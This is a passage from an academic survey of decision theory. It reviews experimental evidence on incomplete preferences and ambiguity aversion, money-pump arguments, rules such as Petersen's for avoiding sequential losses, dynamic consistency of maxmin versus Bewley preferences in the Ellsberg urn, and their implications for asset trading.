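Noise alone also has trouble explaining the other experiments. Cettolin and Riedl's participants rarely chose the toss repeatedly when the alternative was a sure amount, so noise could explain their results only if unknown odds made their choices much noisier. Halevy and colleagues consider a related model in which people randomise because committing to one option takes effort. If someone gives a single number in one round, avoiding that effort can't be worth more to them than about one percentage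 point in the chance of winning. The model assumes the effort is the same in every round, so it cannot explain why the same person gives a wide range in another round.

### Confusion about the choices

Participants may also misunderstand what a coin toss does. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, studied this by explaining the same choice in different ways. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mix. Each participant made a single choice, so no one could hedge across questions. Everyone could bet on white, green or yellow, and some could also let a coin toss decide between green and yellow.

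Without the coin option, an ambiguity-averse person may bet on white, but someone with a single prior will not, because either green or yellow must have a probability of at least 0.5. With the coin option, the toss wins with probability 0.5 whatever the unknown mix, so it is better than white under every prior. Betting on white is then inconsistent with the maxmin rule, the smooth model with ambiguity aversion, and Bewley's model.

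Some participants also watched two short videos. One explained that the toss wins half the time whether the ball is green or yellow, and the other that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. Neither added any information about the payoffs. The table gives the share of participants who bet on white.

| | No coin option | Coin option |
|---|---|---|
| Without videos | 45% | 37% |
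| After both videos | 58% | 23% |

If everyone had understood the choice from the start, the videos should have made no difference. When the coin option was available, the videos changed the overall pattern of choices by a statistically significant amount, and the share choosing the toss rose from 26 to 55 per cent. The changes without the coin option were not significant. Each group had fewer than 65 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

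Confusion therefore accounts for some apparent ambiguity aversion, and some people still bet on white after both explanations even when the toss was clearly better. But confusion doesn't account for all of it, because white remained popular where betting on it is consistent with theories of ambiguity aversion. Kuzmics and colleagues infer from this that people find such behaviour reasonable on reflection. We can't tell from the result whether these people had a complete ranking, because someone with Bewley's preferences who does not rank white against green or yellow may also pick white. In a questionnaire, 17 per cent of those who watched videos without the coin option said their preferences had become less clear, compared with 3 per cent of those who had the option.

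To guard against confusion, Halevy and colleagues required participants to answer every quiz question correctly before moving on, and included three rounds with obvious answers among the 12. Of the 90 people who got at least four of the five quiz questions right at the first attempt, 63 per cent violated the wider class of complete rankings at least once, compared with 73 per cent of the whole sample. Better understanding therefore reduces the violations only modestly. Participants also spent longer on rounds that violated the narrower class, with a median of 42.5 seconds against 31.0 for the others. Rushing is therefore unlikely to explain these violations, although confused people may also take longer.

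### Consistency when people must choose

*Ever since Ellsberg* studies the question without a coin toss. In its experiment, 154 people each made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. The first account had a known 1/3 probability of paying out. The probabilities for the other two were unknown but added up to 2/3. Another 168 people made the same kind of decisions knowing that each account had a probability of 1/3.

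Participants who faced unknown probabilities did not contradict themselves more often than those who faced known ones, as they should have if unknown probabilities had left them without a ranking and they had then chosen haphazardly. The median participant in each group had four pairs of choices that directly contradicted each other. Removing every inconsistency, including cycles of three or more choices, would have required cutting the median participant's budgets by 3.6 per cent with unknown probabilities and 3.2 per cent with known ones.

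The unknown probabilities did affect which theories fitted. Allowing for errors of up to 10 per cent of the budget, expected utility with equal probabilities explained all the choices of 29 per cent of participants. A general class of rankings that allows several priors did so for 68 per cent. Such a flexible class will always fit more people, but the fit improved more for real participants than for simulated ones who made random errors. In a simpler model that weighs the worst case against the best, the best-fitting weights suggested mild ambiguity aversion on average.

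These results favour a complete, mildly ambiguity-averse ranking, at least as a description of what people do when they have to choose. They are weaker evidence against incomplete preferences, because participants could avoid all ambiguity by putting equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts. Someone with no ranking could have followed that rule throughout and looked entirely consistent.

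## Experiments on the source of indecision

The experiments with Cettolin and Riedl's unknown urn and with bets on shapes could detect only imprecise beliefs, because every option had the same two prizes. Nielsen and Rigotti used gambles in which either source of indecision could make preferences incomplete, and then repeated the experiment with known odds.

### Betting on the word of the day

The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster posts a "word of the day" online. Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 Americans over the internet and offered them gambles on whether the word in three days' time would be a verb. Participants saw the 30 words from a past month, 10 of which were verbs, but got no other statistics.

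Two reference gambles appeared throughout. One paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was, and the other paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. Participants compared each of them with the same list of 25 gambles. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

The choice between the two reference gambles shows how either source can leave a gap:

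| Probability of a verb | Utility functions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | x | $14 or $2 |
| 1/3 | √x | $9 or $11 |
| 1/3 | x and √x | Unranked |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | x | Unranked |

A single "I don't know" fits either of the last two rows, so Nielsen and Rigotti also asked participants for their probability of a verb and whether they were certain of it. Those who weren't certain could give a range. Two more groups, of about 150 people each, faced the same gambles with known odds. For a probability of 1/3, for example, the experimenters would draw one of three cards, only one of which said "verb". These gambles are lotteries, so only a participant's tastes can explain a failure to rank them.

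In the main experiment, 39 per cent of participants answered "I don't know" at least once. Those participants gave this answer to only 3.3 of 50 questions on average, and it made up about 3 per cent of comparisons across all participants. People distinguished it from indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93 per cent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know.

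Nielsen and Rigotti also checked that people would answer "I don't know" when they had good reason to. They hid some of the payoffs from 200 new participants. When both gambles paid $14 or the same hidden amount, 3 per cent answered "I don't know", compared with 36 per cent when the hidden amounts differed. When the payoffs were given by deliberately convoluted formulas, about half did.

### The case for imprecise tastes

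| Participants | Ever answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| Unknown odds, unsure of their probability | 43% |
| Unknown odds, sure of their probability | 36% |
| Unknown odds, everyone | 39% |
| Known odds | 37% |

People who were sure of their probability were undecided nearly as often as those who were unsure, and the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. If imprecise beliefs caused most of the gaps in preferences, people who were sure should rarely have been undecided. Among those who were unsure, people with wider probability ranges were no more likely to answer "I don't know". Giving people the odds cut the share who doubted their own probability from 47 to 11 per cent but barely changed the share who were ever undecided. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps come mainly from tastes, here meaning uncertainty about how much risk to take.

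Beliefs may still account for some of the indecision, because with groups of this size, unknown odds could have added as much as eight or nine percentage points to the 37 per cent without the experiment reliably detecting it. Nielsen and Rigotti also compared people who were unsure of their probability with people who had the same probability and knew it was right. For probabilities near one-half, the unsure group answered "I don't know" more often, in 3.0 per cent of comparisons against 2.0 per cent. For probabilities near one-third, the figures were 2.9 and 3.1 per cent.

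The result is also compatible with imprecise beliefs. Participants who were unsure gave probability ranges 19 percentage points wide on average. A risk-neutral person who puts the probability of a verb between 24 and 43 per cent and follows Bewley's unanimity rule would leave 25 of the 48 comparisons between different gambles unranked, or 52 per cent. Participants who were unsure left about 3 per cent unranked. Unless their stated ranges greatly exaggerate their doubts, most of them had imprecise beliefs and ranked the gambles anyway, as someone with a maxmin ranking or a single best guess would.

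A similar calculation for tastes gives a smaller mismatch. Someone who knows that the probability is 1/3 but has both x and √x as utility functions would leave 9 of the 48 comparisons unranked. That is still more than the typical undecided participant reported, so either people's tastes are more precise than this or they also rank many of the pairs on which their utility functions disagree.

### Paying for answers that include "I don't know"

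Experimenters usually give people the option they chose, but someone who answers "I don't know" has chosen nothing. If the experimenter then picks an option at random, people may say "I don't know" to hedge. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told participants that an algorithm would use their rankings to estimate their preferences, then pay them the gamble it predicted they would choose in a question they had never seen. The algorithm would ignore any question they answered with "I don't know".

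One version of the algorithm estimated each person's risk aversion as a single number and used it to choose between a gamble paying $14 or $2 and one paying $9 or $5. The other version kept a list of gambles, which began with ten random ones. Whenever a participant ranked a gamble above the reference gamble, the algorithm replaced an item on the list with a gamble that paid more than the preferred one in both cases. It then paid either a random item from the list or the reference gamble.

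Neither version makes honest answers the best policy for everyone. In the first version, a person whose attitude to risk doesn't fit the formula might get a better prediction by skipping some questions or answering them untruthfully. In the second version, someone who thought the initial list was very good would not want to replace anything on it. Ranking the reference gamble higher had no effect on payment. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that the method is not strictly incentive compatible, but argue that people answered truthfully in practice.

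The evidence for this is fairly good. The two versions reward different kinds of misreporting, yet participants answered "I don't know" in 2.6 per cent of comparisons under one and 2.7 per cent under the other. Participants also answered every question again, with ordinary payment for their choices and without the option to report indifference or say "I don't know". They confirmed 86 per cent of their earlier strict rankings.

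However, when Nielsen and Rigotti showed everyone in a new group a technical description of the estimation, 31 per cent were undecided at least once, compared with 41 per cent of people who could choose whether to read it. This difference also falls just short of significance, but it is larger than the one between people who were sure of their beliefs and people who were unsure. The overall figure of 39 per cent may therefore depend on how experimenters explain the payment. The comparison between known and unknown odds is more reliable, because both groups had the same instructions about payment.

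The repeated questions might also reveal gaps that people didn't report. Participants reversed 14 per cent of their strict rankings when they had to choose. If every reversal indicates a gap, 98 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences. Reversals were most common on the questions that other people most often answered with "I don't know", with correlations of 0.80 or more. But when one gamble paid more in both cases, participants still failed to prefer it 11 per cent of the time. Carelessness could account for many of the reversals, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot separate gaps from random variation in choice.

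### Wide ranges with known odds

In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva found much more apparent indecision using choices that involved no ambiguity. They gave students at the University of California, Irvine, lists of choices between a fixed option and one that improved from row to row. In one list, the fixed option was a coin flip for $20 or nothing and the alternative was a sure sum. In each row, participants chose a number from 0 to 10 that set their chances of receiving each option, so they could take either for certain or mix the two.

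Of the 148 students in the analysis, 79 per cent mixed between the options in more than one row of at least one of three lists. Those who mixed between the coin flip and a sure sum did so, on average, for sums from $5.30 to $11.90. A person with the utility functions √x and x^(4/3), the second of which represents a mild liking for risk, would leave nearly the same range unranked. More than half of the students gave each option at least a 40 per cent chance in a range of rows, so they weren't just adding a small chance of the less favoured option.

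Imprecise beliefs about the odds cannot explain these ranges, but a complete ranking might. Some people may value a mixture above both of its parts because they do not weight probabilities evenly. Cautious expected utility, the rule that values a lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent, does not rank a mixture above both parts when one of them is a sure sum. Suppose someone with the utility functions x and √x considers mixing the coin flip with a sure $8. The flip is worth only $5 under √x, so the mixture is worth less than $8 and this person takes the $8. Other complete rankings allow such mixing, and Agranov and Ortoleva don't claim to have ruled them out.

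The students also completed ordinary versions of the lists, in which they had to pick one option in each row. If the ranges are gaps in people's preferences that they fill cautiously, they should take the sure sum throughout the range, switching to it at the bottom. Most students switched near the middle. When Agranov and Ortoleva counted as part of the range only rows in which students gave each option at least a 40 per cent chance, more than half switched in the lowest quarter of the range or below it. Support for cautious completion therefore depends on how much mixing counts as a sign of indecision.

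### Choices without lotteries

Experiments with ordinary goods involve no probabilities. The gift-card experiment described earlier had a second group of 135 people who could also say they were not choosing now. Gerasimou (2021) analyses both groups in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*. Delaying a choice cost people 30 pence if that menu later determined their reward, and switching to an item they had not selected cost £1.20.

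People could select several cards or none, so their answers could distinguish a tie between two cards from the lack of any ranking between them. Suppose someone selects every card they rank at least as high as everything else on the menu, and delays the choice if there is no such card. If a menu contains two tied cards, this person selects both or neither. They always select neither if the two cards are not ranked against each other.

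Gerasimou compared each person's 50 decisions with this rule, with ordinary utility maximisation, and with the rule of choosing every card that is not strictly worse than another. The summary published with the data (Gerasimou, 2026) reports that about 55 per cent of people made decisions that fitted one of these three models well. Ordinary utility maximisation was the best fit for 33 per cent of people, and one of the two models with incomplete preferences was the best fit for 22 per cent.

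The flexibility of those models may explain why some of the 22 per cent were classified as they were. Six options allow 4,683 complete rankings with or without ties, but more than 75,000 incomplete ones that contain a tie, so a person's mistakes are more likely to fit an incomplete ranking. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) also show, in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, that testing for an incomplete preference can become computationally hard and may even require an infinite dataset.

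Costa-Gomes and colleagues, in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, had earlier let people delay a choice among five headsets. The headsets cost about the same but differed in ways that were hard to compare, such as a well-known brand versus a wireless connection. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35 per cent of participants used the option to delay. People who could delay generally chose more consistently than people who had to choose every time. Those who sometimes delayed also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness.

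These goods involve no stated probabilities, but people can still be unsure about them. In the first of two headset experiments, participants could try the headsets on before making their final choice, so a person might have paid the £1 for delay to find out which was more comfortable. Costa-Gomes and colleagues removed this opportunity in the second experiment, where delay cost 50 pence and gave participants no new information. They accept that delay alone does not show that preferences are incomplete. A buyer may also be unsure how often they will use a headset or visit a particular coffee shop, which is uncertainty about facts rather than tastes.

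### Why the findings seem to conflict

In Cettolin and Riedl's experiments, 48 per cent of people repeatedly chose the coin toss when one of the options was the unknown urn, but 10 per cent did when a sure €7.50 replaced the urn. This suggests that gaps in preferences come from beliefs. Nielsen and Rigotti found almost the same amount of indecision with known and unknown odds, which suggests that the gaps come from tastes.

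The results conflict partly because the researchers counted indecision differently. Cettolin and Riedl looked for people who chose the toss at least twice in 21 questions, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti counted anyone who said "I don't know" even once in 50. At a rate of 3.3 such answers in 50, an undecided participant would give only about 1.4 in 21, which is below Cettolin and Riedl's threshold. The 10 and 37 per cent for known odds are therefore closer than they look. It is harder to explain why unknown odds made a large difference in one experiment and almost none in the other.

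One possible reason is that a toss can hedge against an unknown urn, whereas skipping a question cannot. But hedging explains only part of the difference, since only about a third of the people with this pattern in Cettolin and Riedl's later experiment behaved as if they liked to randomise.

The experiments also differed in how much ambiguity participants faced. Cettolin and Riedl's participants knew nothing about what the second urn contained, while Nielsen and Rigotti's had 30 past words as evidence. People may be willing to act on a best guess when they have some evidence for it, but unable to rank the options when they have none.

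When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, they removed doubts about probability but also brought in attitudes to risk. Someone who evaluates options by both utility functions, x and √x, would be unable to rank the sure sum against known chances of 55, 60, 65 and 70 per cent. Nine in ten participants chose the toss at most once, so few can have both had tastes this imprecise and used the toss whenever they were undecided.

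People may be less sure of their tastes when the options are more complex. Cettolin and Riedl's questions varied only the chance of winning, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles differed in both payoffs. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants tended to answer "I don't know" when the payoffs of the two gambles were far apart, and to report indifference when they were closer. A person can often tell that a slightly better chance of the same prize is worth having, but may struggle to weigh $5 more in one case against $9 less in the other.

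This does not explain Agranov and Ortoleva's wide ranges, since they too compared a simple lottery with sure sums. Their participants could choose any odds in steps of 10 per cent, while Cettolin and Riedl offered only an even toss, which they labelled as indifference. The label might have put off people who were undecided but not indifferent. However, Agranov and Ortoleva mention another experiment, by Permana, that labelled an even draw "I am not sure what to choose" and also found little randomising. We cannot tell from these data whether the scale of odds encourages people to give intermediate answers or lets them express doubts that an even toss is too crude to capture.

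### An experiment that could decide

To identify the source of indecision, experimenters would need to ask the same people to choose between a bet on a verb and a known chance of winning the same prize, and between a lottery with known odds and a sure sum. Half of the participants could have the option to skip a question and half the option to decide by a coin toss, with otherwise identical instructions. Some could also see thousands of past words instead of 30.

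| Participant | Bets on a verb against known chances | Known lotteries against sure sums | Effect of seeing more words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise beliefs only | Often undecided | Ranks nearly all | Fewer gaps |
| Imprecise tastes only | Ranks nearly all | Often undecided | None |
| Both | Often undecided | Often undecided | Fewer gaps in the bets only |
| Complete ranking, likes to hedge against ambiguity | Uses the toss but does not skip | Ranks nearly all | Fewer tosses |

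The word lists matter because evidence about verbs can make participants' beliefs more precise, but not their tastes. Raising the payoff of one option by a few cents would help identify participants who skip a question because they are indifferent.

Karni and Vierø have designed payment schemes that measure imprecision in beliefs and in tastes separately while rewarding truthful answers. Nielsen and Rigotti knew of no one who had tested such schemes on participants, and used simpler unpaid questions about beliefs because their experiment was already complicated. A new experiment would also have to be larger. To reliably detect a rise from 37 to 42 per cent in the share of people who are ever undecided, each group would need about 1,500 participants, roughly five times as many as faced known odds in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment.

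## Choices made in sequence

Someone with incomplete preferences can make two choices, neither of which goes against anything they prefer, and end up worse off than when they started. A complete maxmin ranking rules this out as long as the person learns nothing between the choices. But new information can reverse the preferences of someone who uses maxmin and lead them to abandon their plan.

### The money pump

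The person with the utility functions x and √x does not rank a coin flip for $100 against a sure $36 or a sure $37. Suppose they hold the $37.

1. A trader offers them the coin flip for the $37. The two are unranked, so they may accept.
2. The trader then offers them $36 for the flip. These are also unranked, so they may accept again.

They have now exchanged $37 for $36. The same money pump works when the gaps in preference come from beliefs. In the red-ball case, someone with Bewley's preferences may swap a sure 0.41 for the bet f, and then f for a sure 0.4.

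Indifference does not carry this risk, because someone who prefers $37 to $36 cannot be indifferent between the flip and each sum. In *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, Mandler (2009) separates the two conditions by whether a series of trades can leave a person with a worse option than the one they started with. This can happen when the options traded are unranked, but not when the person is indifferent between them.

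If the trader has only this coin flip to offer, repeated trades can take the person from just under $50 to just over $25, but no lower, because they strictly prefer the flip to $25. A trader who can also offer flips for smaller prizes could take them lower. For example, a flip for $80 is unranked against any sum between $20 and $40.

### What the pump assumes

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a stronger case, in which someone's preferences run in a circle. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers the cup with less sugar in each pair. But they can taste the difference between one and three, and prefer three. They want to make every trade in the circle and will pay a little for each. The person with the coin flip could decline either trade, so the pump shows only that their preferences permit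 a loss.

Gustafsson also requires that the person know all the offers in advance, since a rational person can lose to someone who knows more. Knowing the offers does not by itself protect the person with the coin flip. Suppose they know about both offers and expect to decide on the second by tossing a coin. Accepting the first offer then gives them an equal chance of ending up with the flip or with $36. This is worth $43 under x and about $30 under √x, so they do not rank it against $37 and may still accept the first offer.

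The pump further assumes that preferences stay the same throughout. Someone who came to prefer the flip after choosing it would refuse the $36.

The most contentious premise is what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that the person can still reach. When the trader offers $36, the person can no longer get the $37, so on this view it should make no difference that they once had it. Without this premise, they can rationally refuse the second trade because they remember the first.

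### Keeping the status quo

A person can also avoid the pump by trading only for something they strictly prefer, as Bewley's inertia assumption requires. Every trade is then an improvement, so by transitivity they can never end up with something worse than they started with.

Their choices can still look intransitive. They keep $36 when offered the flip, and keep the flip when offered $37, but they exchange $36 for $37. Mandler (2005) defends such patterns as rational in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*. In his later book, *Economics without Preferences*, he argues that people who lack preference judgments put their other goals at risk if they choose arbitrarily, and that keeping the status quo is the most obvious protection. On this account, the well-documented tendency to stick with what one has need not be a mistake.

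Following the rule costs money when the offers come in the opposite order. Someone who holds $36 could swap it for the flip and then swap the flip for $37. If they refuse the first trade because the options are unranked, they miss a free dollar. Planning ahead helps only if they suspend the rule after the first trade, because the flip is then the new status quo and following the rule means keeping it.

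### Refusing anything worse than an earlier option

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that handles both orders. He was replying to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued in a forum debate about artificial agents that incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses.

The rule adapts one in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). A person following it compares the results of the available plans and discards any plan whose result is strictly worse than another's. At later choices, they also discard any plan that is worse than one they turned down earlier.

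| Starts with | Offers, in order | Can end with under the status quo rule | Can end with under Petersen's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $37 | Flip, then $36 | $37 | $37 or the flip |
| $36 | Flip, then $37 | $36 | $37 or the flip |

Petersen proves that someone who knows all the coming offers and follows this rule never ends up with an option worse than another they could have had. He extends the result to cases where chance events occur between choices. If the person picks an acceptable plan at each step, the proof requires the assumption that the probability of an event does not depend on what they would do after it. The proof does not need this assumption if they work backwards from the last choice.

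The rule violates decision-tree separability. The person refuses to trade the flip for $36 only because they used to have $37, whereas someone who had received the flip as a gift could accept. This violation seems mild, because the past affects the choice only when present preferences leave it open, so the person never has to take an option they currently consider worse.

### Does the rule complete the ranking?

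A person who follows Petersen's rule may begin to act as if they had a complete ranking. After giving up $37 for the flip, they will refuse $36, just as someone who ranked the flip above $36 would.

Petersen replies that the person could have chosen either $37 or the flip at the start. He compares this person to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it preferred the water.

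The reply is less convincing when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the person gives up $49 for the flip, believing this is their last decision. If someone later offers to buy the flip, the rule makes them refuse any sum below $49, as if the flip were worth at least that much. Yet they don't rank the flip against any sum between $25 and $49.

Petersen shows that this process has limits. Options always remain open if the person does not rank them against each other and considers no other option better than any of them. He also shows that if a person's options fall into separate classes, with every pair comparable within a class and no pair comparable across classes, at least as many options remain open as there are classes.

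The coin-flip example has no such classes, because the person can compare $20 with both the flip and $37 but cannot compare the flip with $37. The same problem arises under the unanimity rule whenever some outcome is bad enough to be comparable with everything, so the guarantee about classes does not apply to most of the preferences discussed here.

The rule can therefore settle many choices that a person's preferences leave open, but how it settles them depends on the person's history. Someone with the same preferences who began with the flip could sell it for $26. Their preferences do not favour either pattern of behaviour, so the rule has not revealed a hidden ranking.

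### The three-colour urn

A maxmin person is safe from the pump because their ranking is complete and transitive. They would trade $37 for the flip only if they considered the flip at least as good, and they would then refuse to trade it for $36. They run into difficulty when they learn something between choices.

Ellsberg described another urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) studies a version in which a person learns partway through whether the ball is one of the two uncertain colours. Suppose the person thinks that between 15 and 45 of the 90 balls are black. Each bet pays 1 unit of utility if it wins and 0 otherwise.

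| Bet | Chance of winning at first | Chance of winning if the ball is not yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.333 | 0.4 to 0.667 |
| Black | 0.167 to 0.5 | 0.333 to 0.6 |
| Red or yellow | 0.5 to 0.833 | 0.4 to 0.667 |
| Black or yellow | 0.667 | 0.333 to 0.6 |

At first, the maxmin person prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, because the lowest probabilities of the two are 0.667 and 0.5. They then learn that the ball is not yellow and update every prior by Bayes' rule. If there are 15 black balls, for example, red now has a probability of 30/45. Across all the priors, the lowest probability of red is now 0.4 and that of black is 0.333, so the person now prefers red.

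They change their mind even though both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. At first, the payoff on yellow hedges the bet on black, because fewer black balls mean more yellow ones. They lose this hedge when they learn that the ball isn't yellow.

A different method of updating would not help if it depended only on the news. The person initially prefers red to black, but prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. Once they rule out yellow, both choices are between red and black, so they must reverse one of their preferences unless they now consider red and black equally good.

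### Paying for a plan, or for ignorance

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that such reversals count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. An earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), adopts Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains what it involves. Al-Najjar and Weinstein apply this test to the consequences of Ellsberg's choices over time.

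Suppose the person can take the bet on red or yellow for free. For a fee of 0.05, they can instead take a bet that pays on yellow and lets them choose between red and black after they hear whether the ball is yellow. They plan to choose black, which makes the second bet worth 0.617 after the fee, compared with 0.5 for the free one. They pay the fee, hear that the ball is not yellow, and choose red. This leaves them with the same bet they could have had for free, so they are 0.05 worse off whatever the colour of the ball.

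A person who foresees the reversal will not pay this fee, but they may pay to avoid the news. If they can commit to black-or-yellow now, they get a bet worth 0.667. If they hear the news first, they will end up with red-or-yellow, worth 0.5. They would give up as much as 0.167 to remain ignorant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare them to a statistician who chooses not to look at all of the data.

Defenders of foresight can point out that people often restrict their own future choices, as when a smoker throws away their cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that a smoker cannot reason away a physical craving, whereas a person can revise how they think about uncertainty. But the maxmin person may not consider either preference a mistake, since the news removed a hedge that had existed before it. The objection is strongest against someone who defends maxmin as a way to handle poor information,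 because this person would pay to have less information.

### Updating to fit the plan

The person could also carry out their original plan. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) developed updating methods that make this possible. After the news, the person applies Bayes' rule to only some of their priors, and which ones they keep can depend on the plan and on the options they had. Someone who planned to bet on black-or-yellow could drop every prior with fewer than 20 black balls. The lowest probabilities of red and black would then both be 0.4, so they would have no reason to abandon black. Someone who planned to bet on red alone could keep all the priors.

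Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that these two people have learned the same thing and should not draw different conclusions. They also describe a case in which money already spent affects the choice. Suppose the person starts without a prize on yellow but can pay to add one before hearing the news. If this costs less than 0.333, they pay and plan to bet on black. If it costs more, they do not pay, and they plan to bet on red. After learning that the ball is not yellow, they face the same choice in both cases, but the colour they bet on depends on the price of adding the prize.

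Hanany and Klibanoff accept that the past matters in this way. They argue that if what happens if yellow is drawn affects how a person ranks red and black beforehand, consistency requires it to keep affecting that ranking afterwards. This is coherent, but it departs further from separability than Petersen's rule does. The person has to change which priors they use, whereas someone with incomplete preferences can keep all of theirs.

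### Restricting the set of priors

Epstein and Schneider instead look for sets of priors that never produce a reversal. They show that maxmin preferences remain consistent over time exactly when the set is "rectangular" and the person updates every prior by Bayes' rule. In the urn, a rectangular set pairs every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red given that the ball is not yellow.

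The original set is not rectangular, because each number of black balls fixes both chances. Adding the missing combinations gives these values before the news:

| Bet | Original priors | Rectangular priors |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Black or yellow | 0.667 | 0.444 |

The person now prefers red-or-yellow from the start, so they have nothing to reverse. But they no longer make Ellsberg's choice, as Epstein and Schneider acknowledge. The larger set also includes priors that give red a probability as low as 0.2, although the person knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the set of probabilities a person considers possible from the set that represents their preferences. The second set can also reflect reasoning about future choices.

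Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the person will learn. The original set would cause no reversal if the person learned whether the ball is red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that a theory of rational choice should not work only for convenient kinds of news. Epstein and Schneider concede that consistency is problematic for the urn, but consider it natural in many economic models. An investor might think, for instance, that a price has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of rising at each step, whatever it did before. Building the set one step at a time makes it rectangular without adding any probabilities the investor would reject.

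Other models of ambiguity aversion face similar restrictions. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds a comparable condition for the smooth model. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) studies preferences that let a person evaluate acts one period at a time. Under a standard monotonicity condition, these preferences have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that adding the same utility to two acts in every state never changes how the person ranks them. Maxmin preferences have this property, but the smooth model with φ(x) = −1/x does not.

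### Why Bewley's rule avoids the reversal

Al-Najjar and Weinstein do not extend their criticism to Bewley's incomplete preferences, which keep full independence. Suppose two bets f and g pay the same if the ball is yellow, and let E be the event that it is not. Under any prior P,

expected utility of f − expected utility of g = P(E) × (the same difference after learning E).

P(E) is positive, so the bet that is better under a given prior before the news is still better under that prior afterwards. The priors therefore agree on the better bet after the news exactly when they agreed before it. The maxmin ranking of the bets can change, however, because the rule can use one prior to value f and another to value g.

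With the priors in the urn example, someone with Bewley's preferences does not rank a bet on red or yellow against a bet on black or yellow. After learning that the ball is not yellow, they do not rank red against black either. They therefore have no preference to reverse, but they can still lose the 0.05 fee. Because they do not rank the free bet on red or yellow against a bet on black or yellow that costs 0.05, they may pay for the second bet and then choose red when they learn that the ball is not yellow.

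Petersen's rule prevents this loss. Choosing red would leave the person with the bet on red or yellow minus the fee, which is worse than the free bet they turned down. They must therefore choose black, and they don't prefer red to black. A maxmin person who followed the same rule would have to choose black even though they strictly preferred red.

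## Markets, welfare and advice

Two traders with the same tastes and the same priors can behave differently in a market if one uses the maxmin rule and the other leaves some portfolios unranked. An economist who treats the two models as interchangeable can mispredict who trades and at what price, and can misjudge whether a trade makes people better off.

### An asset that pays on red

Suppose an asset pays 1 if the ball is red and nothing otherwise. The traders care only about expected money, and the probability of red ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 across their priors. A Bewley trader follows the unanimity rule and, by inertia, changes position only if the new one is better under every prior.

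For a trader who holds none of the asset, buying a unit at price p has an expected gain of 0.3 − p in the worst case. Selling short, which means taking p now and promising to pay 1 if the ball is red, has an expected gain of p − 0.6 in the worst case. Both are negative when p is between 0.3 and 0.6, so the maxmin trader strictly prefers to stay out. The Bewley trader also stays out, but without preferring to. At a price of 0.45, for example, buying has an expected gain of 0.15 under the highest prior and an expected loss of 0.15 under the lowest, so the Bewley trader cannot rank it against staying out.

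If each trader starts with one unit, keeping it is worth 0.3 to the maxmin trader, who sells at any price above that. The Bewley trader sells only when the price exceeds 0.6, the highest probability of red they consider possible.

| Starting position | Maxmin trader | Bewley trader with inertia |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays out between 0.3 and 0.6 | Stays out between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Owns one unit | Sells above 0.3 | Sells above 0.6 |
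| Owes one unit (sold short) | Buys it back below 0.6 | Buys it back below 0.3 |

Dow and Werlang (1992) noticed this difference in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*. In a passage that Karni and Vierø quote, they attribute a "tendency not to trade" to incomplete preferences and "a tendency not to hold a position" to maxmin preferences.

Their own model assumes complete preferences. An investor divides wealth between a safe and an uncertain asset, and uses Schmeidler's weights, which need not add up to 1, in place of probabilities. The 1988 version, *Uncertainty Aversion and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, shows that this investor neither buys nor sells short over a range of prices, whereas an investor with a single prior has exactly one such price. The range widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty. The model explains why people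 stay out of a market, but it doesn't explain why those already in it refuse to sell.

However, a refusal to sell does not prove that preferences are incomplete. *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty* (Dana and Riedel, 2010) describes a person who values each position by its lowest expected gain over what they started with. For an owner, the lowest expected gain from selling at price p is p − 0.6, so this person also will not sell for less than 0.6. Their ranking is complete, but it changes with their starting position. An economist can therefore describe the reluctant seller with either fixed, incomplete preferences or a complete ranking that depends on the starting position.

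### Prices in the whole market

Suppose some traders own a unit, others own none, and everyone has the priors above and plenty of cash. If they all use the maxmin rule, the market clears at 0.3, because there are only sellers at prices between 0.3 and 0.6 and only buyers below 0.3. If they are all Bewley traders with inertia, the market clears without any trade at every price from 0.3 to 0.6.

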